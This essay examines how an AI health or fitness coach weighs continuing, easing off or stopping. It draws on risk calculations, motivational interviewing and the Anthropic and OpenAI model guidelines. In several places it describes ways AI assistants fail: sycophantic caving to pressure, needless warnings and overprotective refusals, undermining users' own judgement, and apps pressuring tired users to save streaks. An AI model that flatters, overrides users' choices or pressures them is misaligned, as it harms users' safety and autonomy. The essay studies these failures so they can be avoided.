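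A coach should change its advice in response to new facts, but not pressure. If it has advised against tomorrow's run and the runner writes "but I really want to", the advice should stay the same. If it has approved the run and the runner adds "the pain has moved to one spot on my shin", it should change its advice at once. A developer can test for both behaviors by adding a second message to each pair, with only pressure in one and a new fact in the other.

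Giving the model room to reason may help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when replies were too short for a model to finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed the correction of real mistakes. With longer replies, suppressing one no longer suppressed the other, and pushback led to more corrections than errors. An app that limits its coach to one-line answers may therefore make the problem worse, although the model can reason out of sight and still send a short reply.

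After complaints about flattery in 2025, OpenAI faced complaints that its next model lacked warmth. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting people choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. This proposal has not been tested in a trial. A "challenge me" setting would also suit a hesitant beginner far better than someone who exercises compulsively, so the coach would need to challenge some users to rest.

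Therapists and other experts interviewed for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) disagreed about how much a chatbot should go along with a client. Some valued validation, while others thought constant agreement fed avoidance. One described a middle course of accepting that the client doesn't want to continue today and making sure the subject comes up again another day. A coach could do the same for the runner who wants to skip tonight's heel raises: "That's fine. The tendon is settling well, so there's no medical reason to rest it. Shall we plan them for tomorrow?"

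## How an AI coach can decide between pressing on, easing off and stopping

Physiotherapists, trainers, therapists and teachers consider similar things when deciding whether someone should continue: what the discomfort signals, how strong it is, whether it is getting better or worse, how the person recovers, what they can still do, and how much damage a wrong decision would cause.

| | Rehabilitation | Exercise | Exposure therapy | Learning |
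|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the discomfort signals | Load on a sensitive or injured part, sometimes new damage | How hard the body is working | How much danger the person expects | A gap between the task and what the learner knows |
| Acceptable level | Moderate, up to an agreed pain score | Depends on fitness and the purpose of the session | Whatever the person has agreed to face | Any, while the learner still has new ideas |
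| Good trend | Steady or falling from week to week | The same pace feels easier | The feared outcome seems less likely | Fewer hints, and different mistakes |
| Recovery afterwards | Back to normal by the next morning | Breath back in minutes, soreness gone in days, no delayed crash | Able to get on with the day, even if still anxious | Can still do it some days later |
| Effect on function | No limp or weakness | Pace and form hold up | Does more of what they used to avoid | Solves problems without help |
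| If "carry on" was wrong | A flare-up, or occasionally a rupture or fracture | Usually fatigue, very rarely death | Usually a bad hour, but worse if the danger is real | Lost time and confidence |
| If "stop" was wrong | A weaker tendon or joint | Lost fitness | A stronger habit of avoidance | A skill not learned |

Most of these mistakes are reversible if someone notices them soon. The main exceptions are physical injuries and emergencies, so a coach needs to be most careful there.

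### Where the comparison breaks down

A tendon that hurts at 8 out of 10 is probably carrying too much load. Fear at 80 out of 100 shows that a person expects danger, but is poor evidence of actual danger. A coach that applied a pain limit to fear would end many exposure exercises before the person had learned anything.

Treating a possible injury as a fear to be tested through exposure is more dangerous than the opposite mistake. Exposure is safe only because someone has already judged the feared harm to be unlikely. A runner who keeps going to find out whether they have a stress fracture could break the bone.

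Easing off also works differently in each setting. A lighter heel raise still loads the tendon. In exposure therapy, cutting an hour's wait to ten minutes may remove the part that helps, so it is usually better to choose an easier task, such as touching a café door handle, and wait the full hour. A student who gets a hint still does most of the work, but half the proof may contain all the difficult steps.

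An AI coach should check on someone the next morning for most tendon problems, two days later for post-exertional malaise, and perhaps after a week for a student.

Some problems could call for either pressing on or stopping. If a man with panic disorder feels his heart pounding on a steep hill, the cause could be ordinary effort, panic or a heart problem. The coach should ask about chest pressure, faintness and an irregular heartbeat before treating the sensation as fear, because a needless medical check takes an afternoon and a missed heart attack could kill him. If a doctor has examined him and found his heart healthy, he can practise tolerating the pounding. That examination would not cover a new symptom, such as chest pressure.

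### When pressing on is worth the risk

A short calculation can combine the chance of harm with the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the discomfort signals harm. Let *B* be the benefit of continuing if it does not, and *H* the harm of continuing if it does. If stopping counts as zero, the average result of pressing on is

*(1 − p) × B − p × H*

This is above zero, and pressing on therefore beats stopping, when

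*p < B ÷ (B + H)*

The referral rule in the previous discussion of triage has the same form, except that the downside is a needless appointment instead of a lost session.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A runner has a new ache in the lower leg and wants to do today's run. The run is worth 1 unit if the ache is harmless, but running on a serious injury would lose 50 units, because the runner would miss about fifty sessions. Pressing on is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious injury is below the threshold of 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If 5% of people with such an ache have a serious injury, the average result of pressing on is 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55 units. The runner should not press on, even though the ache is harmless 19 times out of 20.

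A good question can change this, such as whether the pain is in one spot that is sore to press. The *likelihood ratio* of an answer is how common it is among people with the injury divided by how common it is among people without it. Suppose "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 8 and "no" has one of 0.3. A 5% chance of injury is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives 8 to 19 (about 30%) for "yes" and 0.3 to 19 (about 1.6%) for "no". A "yes" puts the runner far above the 2% threshold and a "no" puts them just below it, so if the only choices are to run or stop, the answer determines which to recommend.

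### Adding a third option

The runner could also cycle instead of running. Suppose cycling keeps half the benefit and causes a tenth of the harm, because it puts much less force on the leg. Now imagine 2,200 runners who report the same ache, of whom 5%, or 110, have the injury. Given the likelihood ratios above, 80 of the injured runners answer "yes" and 30 answer "no". Of the 2,090 without the injury, 190 answer "yes" and 1,900 answer "no".

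| What the coach advises | Total result, in units of one run |
|---|---|
| Everyone runs | −3,410 |
| Everyone stops | 0 |
| Everyone cycles | +495 |
| Those who say "no" run, the rest stop | +400 |
| Those who say "no" cycle, the rest stop | +800 |

Asking the question is much better than sending everyone out to run. But 30 injured runners answer "no", and the harm to them cancels most of the benefit to the other 1,900. With these numbers, telling everyone to cycle without asking does slightly better than asking and letting those who answer "no" run. The best policy combines the question with the easier session. Running is best only when the chance of injury is below about 1%, cycling between 1% and 9%, and stopping above that.

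Easing off is the best option here because it removes far more harm than benefit. If easing off meant running half the distance, with half the benefit and half the harm, it would never be the best of the three. A coach should therefore look for a change that takes the load off the painful part, instead of automatically suggesting less of the same activity.

### Why the numbers are hard to know

Serious injuries are more common among people at a sports clinic than among people who message a chatbot after every run, so the chance of harm depends on who is asking. Many published likelihood ratios come from clinicians who pressed on the bone themselves, which is more reliable than a typed answer. "It's in one spot" and "it hurts when I press there" often go together, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

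The harm is just as uncertain. With *B* at 1, the threshold is 9% if *H* is 10, 2% if *H* is 50 and 0.5% if *H* is 200. A 5% risk would be acceptable only in the first case, and a coach often cannot tell which case applies. For a student stuck on a proof, the harm of another ten minutes may be no greater than the possible benefit, which gives a threshold of at least 50%. A coach can therefore reasonably let a student keep struggling at a risk of harm that would be too high for a runner.

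The benefit of one session is easy to underestimate because skipping once hardly matters, even though skipping at every twinge ruins the plan. The benefit also depends on what the person cares about, which no sensor can measure. If the run is a marathon the runner has waited three years to enter, *B* might be 30 instead of 1. With *H* at 50, the threshold then rises from 2% to about 38%.

An AI coach can also be wrong to assume that a user who stops will come to no harm. An untreated blood clot can still harm a user who rests, so the alternative to pressing on has to be medical care.

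The risk calculation is more useful for deciding what to ask than for telling the user "your risk is 1.6%", which would be falsely precise. A question is worth asking if a plausible answer would change whether the coach recommends pressing on, easing off or stopping. If someone reports crushing chest pressure during a run, no answer they type could make continuing sensible, so the coach should tell them to stop and call an ambulance before asking anything.

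### A conversation about a sore knee

Suppose a 45-year-old beginner is eight weeks from a 10 km race. She tells her coach that her knee has ached since yesterday's run and asks whether to do the 5 km on today's plan. Nothing in her message suggests an emergency.

The coach should know whose goal the race is. If it has never asked, it can say, "Is this race something you want to do, or did somebody talk you into it?" If her sister entered her and she hates running, swimming may serve her better than an adjusted running plan. She says she wants to finish the race and does not mind how slowly, so missing today's run is unlikely to stop her from reaching her goal. The coach needs to ask whose goal it is at the start of a plan and when something changes, but not before every session.

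The coach then asks the one or two questions whose answers could change its advice. The answer to "Is the knee swollen, or has it buckled or locked?" could show that the problem is medical rather than a matter of training. The answer to "Is it better or worse than last night?" could show whether the knee is settling. The answer to "How motivated are you, from 1 to 10?" would not change today's advice. The coach should send the two useful questions on their own, not at the end of a page of advice.

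She replies that the knee is not swollen, has not given way and feels better than last night. The coach suggests a smaller step: "How about 20 minutes of walking and jogging on the flat today? If the pain goes above 4 or you start to limp, walk home. If the knee is swollen tomorrow, don't run, and see a physiotherapist this week. Does that sound right to you?"

The stopping rule, unlike "listen to your body", lists things she can observe and what to do about each one. She agrees to it before setting out, when she is not tired, embarrassed about turning back or 500 metres short of a round-number distance. If she thinks 4 is too high, she and the coach can lower it.

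The next morning, the coach asks how the knee feels. A general chatbot that cannot message her first can suggest that she set a reminder to report the score. If the knee has returned to normal, she can repeat the session and then extend it. The coach should teach her the rule well enough that, after a few weeks, she can use it without asking about every twinge.

These steps need some adjustment in other situations. When asking about goals, the coach should find out whether the student wants to learn the method or only needs the answer. In an exposure exercise, the person and the therapist have already agreed on the goal and length, so the coach should not reopen those decisions partway through. The coach should stop the exercise if there is real danger or the person withdraws consent. It should not stop because fear reaches a set level, since leaving would then reward the person for becoming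 frightened.

### What motivational interviewing adds

The question about whose race it is comes from the same tradition as *motivational interviewing*, a counselling style that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, originally for people with drinking problems. It is meant for people who have reasons both to change and to stay as they are. Counsellors call the reasons for changing *change talk* and those against it *sustain talk*. If a counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it, so the counsellor asks open questions and reflects the answers back. Clients then hear themselves explain why they might want to change.

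If the beginner says she is too tired to run but felt good after Sunday's session, a coach might reply, "You're worn out tonight, and you also liked how Sunday felt. What would you like to do?" Here the coach mentions both sides without pretending to have no view, and it can give its opinion if she wants it.

The evidence for motivational interviewing is positive but modest. A 2024 *BMJ* review by Zhu and colleagues combined 97 randomised trials with 27,811 participants. Compared with the control conditions, programmes that included motivational interviewing increased physical activity by the equivalent of about 1,300 steps a day. The benefit shrank over time, with no good evidence that it lasted beyond a year. More importantly, these programmes did no better than programmes of similar intensity without motivational interviewing. A 2010 review by Lundahl and colleagues, covering 119 studies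 on various behaviours, found a similar pattern. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations against weak comparisons, such as a waiting list, and a non-significant 0.09 against other specific treatments.

Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from regular attention and a plan. There is still reason to use the method, because it works about as well as the alternatives and leaves the decision with the client.

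Language models can imitate the style of motivational interviewing well. For *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 possible clients before building a coach on GPT-4. The interviews led them to three principles: help people find their own way instead of prescribing, tailor advice to their circumstances, and avoid judging them. The coach ran the opening conversation of an established Stanford University programme, asking about goals and obstacles before proposing a plan. In a test with 16 people, trained raters judged 93% of its coded behaviours to be consistent with motivational interviewing or neutral. It also did better than GPT-4 without the added design.

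Each person had only one supervised session, so the test could not show whether anyone became more active. The same group's later app, Bloom, used a similar approach and increased activity no more than a version without a language model did. The coach also sometimes failed to bring up relevant data from people's wearables, which would be a serious weakness if the data showed a sudden jump in running distance.

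A coach that follows motivational interviewing too closely could miss an injury. Suppose a runner writes, "I don't feel like doing the heel raises. The tendon's been worse every morning." If the coach treats this as sustain talk, it will reflect the statement back and ask why the exercises matter to the runner. But a tendon that is worse every morning also fails a check in the pain-monitoring model, and the coach should address that before discussing motivation.

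A training method from the University of Utah shows how this could go wrong. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a coach model practises with a simulated client that learns to produce messages the coach handles badly. Another language model classifies the client as engaged, ambivalent, resistant, emotional or just giving information, then scores the coach from 1 to 5 on encouraging change talk, responding to sustain talk, and empathy. The classification makes sense because a reply that suits an engaged client may be premature for someone who is upset.

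None of the three scores measures whether the advice is safe, though. The list of errors includes planning too early, arguing for change, reassurance and unsolicited advice. Penalising reassurance would suit a person with OCD who has asked the same question four times, but penalising unsolicited advice would be dangerous if it discouraged the coach from telling someone with a swollen calf and breathlessness to call an ambulance. Human counsellors usually ask permission before giving advice, but not in an emergency. A developer using this kind of training would need a separate safety check that overrides the coaching scores.

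### Who decides

An adult may reasonably take a risk that a coach advises against. A runner who has waited three years for a marathon may prefer to run it with a sore tendon and accept two months of rehabilitation afterwards. The coach should explain what could happen, how uncertain it is, and what the alternatives are. If the runner still wants to race, the coach can help them plan a slower pace, a place to drop out, and the week after the race. Refusing to discuss the race would not stop the runner and would leave them with less information.

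This depends on the person being able to decide. Heat stroke, drunkenness and severe starvation can all impair judgement. A runner who becomes confused on a hot day has not made an informed choice to continue, even if they agreed beforehand to "finish at any cost". The choice also has to be theirs to make. A climber with a numb hand may accept a risk to themselves, but not to the partner whose rope they are holding.

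People can stop a session without giving a reason. The coach may ask once whether something is wrong, since they might report a symptom, and may remind them why they started, but then it should accept their decision. It can encourage a runner by giving accurate information and leaving the choice open, as in "You've done five at this pace, and your breathing settled after each one." Saying "Don't let yourself down" is pressure because it attaches shame to stopping. An app can also apply pressure without words, by threatening to erase a 40-day streak.

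Earlier promises complicate the right to quit. The person at the toilet door asked the coach, while calm, to help them stay for an hour, and now wants to leave. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes a milder case from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A user has asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later tells it to order a chocolate lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order without comment or to refuse outright. GPT should ask whether the user is making an intentional exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

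A coach could ask the person at the door, "Do you want to change the plan, or would you like to give it five more minutes and then decide?" This respects both their earlier request and their present one. Waiting five minutes also prolongs the exposure, so the coach has to offer the choice sincerely and accept the answer. The approach would fail for someone who exercises compulsively and has told the coach never to let them skip a run, because that instruction is part of the problem and the coach should not help them follow it.

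Minors need more protection because they have less experience and often depend on adults who want them to continue. Suppose a 15-year-old gymnast has low back pain that gets worse when she arches backwards, and her trainer expects her to compete on Saturday. The pain could come from a stress fracture, a known risk in young gymnasts. Her willingness to compete is weak evidence of consent if she fears losing her place. An AI coach should advise her to stop the painful movements, get examined and tell a parent. It could also help her plan what to say to the trainer.

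OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out similar commitments for 13- to 17-year-olds. They include putting safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging support from people offline, and treating teenagers as neither small children nor adults. The company also asks for extra care with dangerous activities, body image and disordered eating. If it cannot determine a user's age, it intends to apply the under-18 rules by default, so some adults will get a more cautious coach than they need.

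Vulnerable users do not always need more caution. A person with OCD may need less reassurance than other users, and a patient whose back has healed but who is afraid to bend may need encouragement to do it. The coach should adapt its advice to the user's particular vulnerability and, where possible, to the plan of a clinician who knows them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Developers of general chatbots have to settle the same questions for millions of people. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing the character and values it hopes its model Claude will have. OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

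OpenAI wants its models to follow a *chain of command*, in which the company's rules come before developers' instructions and developers' instructions come before users'. It says it does not want a model to pursue the good of humanity on its own initiative, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. Anthropic also sets priorities and a few absolute limits, but it generally prefers to explain its reasons and rely on Claude's judgement.

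| | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | Needless warnings and lectures are failures. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards letting them choose. | Many defaults give way to context, so that the model is not overprotective. GPT should not replace the user's judgement with its own. |
| Wellbeing | Claude should care about people's long-term flourishing and avoid encouraging a dependence they would not endorse on reflection. | GPT can point out consequences the user may have missed, and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. |
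| Honesty | Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people consider kind. | GPT should be truthful about what it knows and where it is unsure, and should not guess which view the user wants to hear. |
| Deference | Claude can voice concerns but should respect decisions that are the user's to make. | Users direct the work within limits that OpenAI and developers set. |

On most coaching questions, the two documents lead to similar behaviour. A model that followed either would tell the marathon runner about the risk and then help them prepare. Both companies also object to empty praise. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask GPT to take a particular side, but that GPT should otherwise approach questions objectively. A runner could therefore ask for the strongest argument for running tomorrow, and the coach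 could give it without presenting it as balanced advice.

OpenAI comes closest to addressing persistence in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, which says that a user might recognise on reflection that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments." GPT can raise this possibility and help the user think about it, but should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. If a student wants to learn but asks for the solution, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between getting the answer and working on it together. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

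This is sound advice for someone who has time to reflect, but it is less helpful when discomfort interferes with reflection, as it may at a distress level of 85. Anthropic's test of whether a person would endorse something on reflection has the same limitation. Users are entitled to decide both when they make a plan and when they want to abandon it, and neither company explains how long a coach should keep reminding them of the plan once they want to stop.

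Neither company sets a level of risk at which a coach should change its advice, either. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives examples in which the threshold varies. A user chopping vegetables with a loose grip should get a specific comment about the grip, and merely recommending professional guidance counts as unhelpful. But a first-time chainsaw user should be advised to seek professional guidance. This fits the calculation above, because a chainsaw can do far more harm than a kitchen knife. If the model is watching by video, it should stay silent when someone briefly leaves a pan on a lit stove, but speak up when black smoke appears. The developer of a coach has to decide where a sore tendon falls between these examples.

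The documents also give little guidance on reassurance. The 2025 Spec tells the model to acknowledge distress and avoid "unrealistic reassurances" in mental health conversations. But repeated reassurance about a door handle can do harm even when each answer is realistic, and a rule about the accuracy of a single answer does not address this. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. A person following a therapist's plan could use this to avoid interruptions, but Claude would still have to judge whether a vivid memory of danger was a sign of risk.

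Users may not object when a model takes over too much of a decision. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might undermine users' judgement. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgement. A coach that simply tells users what to do each day may therefore be popular, and ratings alone would not show that they had stopped learning to judge for themselves.

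Commercial pressure creates another gap. A fitness company might build a coach on one of these models and instruct it to protect users' streaks. Anthropic lets companies customise Claude but not turn it against users' basic interests, and it wants Claude to give basic safety information when a life is at risk. OpenAI lets developers change many defaults, within limits. An instruction to hide a warning sign would clearly break Anthropic's rules. An instruction to say "just ten minutes to save your streak!" to a tired user with a mildly sore knee is much harder to classify, because it would be good advice for many users.

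The companies' models also do not always behave as intended. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. So a developer would have to test the finished coach with the streak instruction switched on, using paired cases in which carrying on is safe for one user and unsafe for the other.
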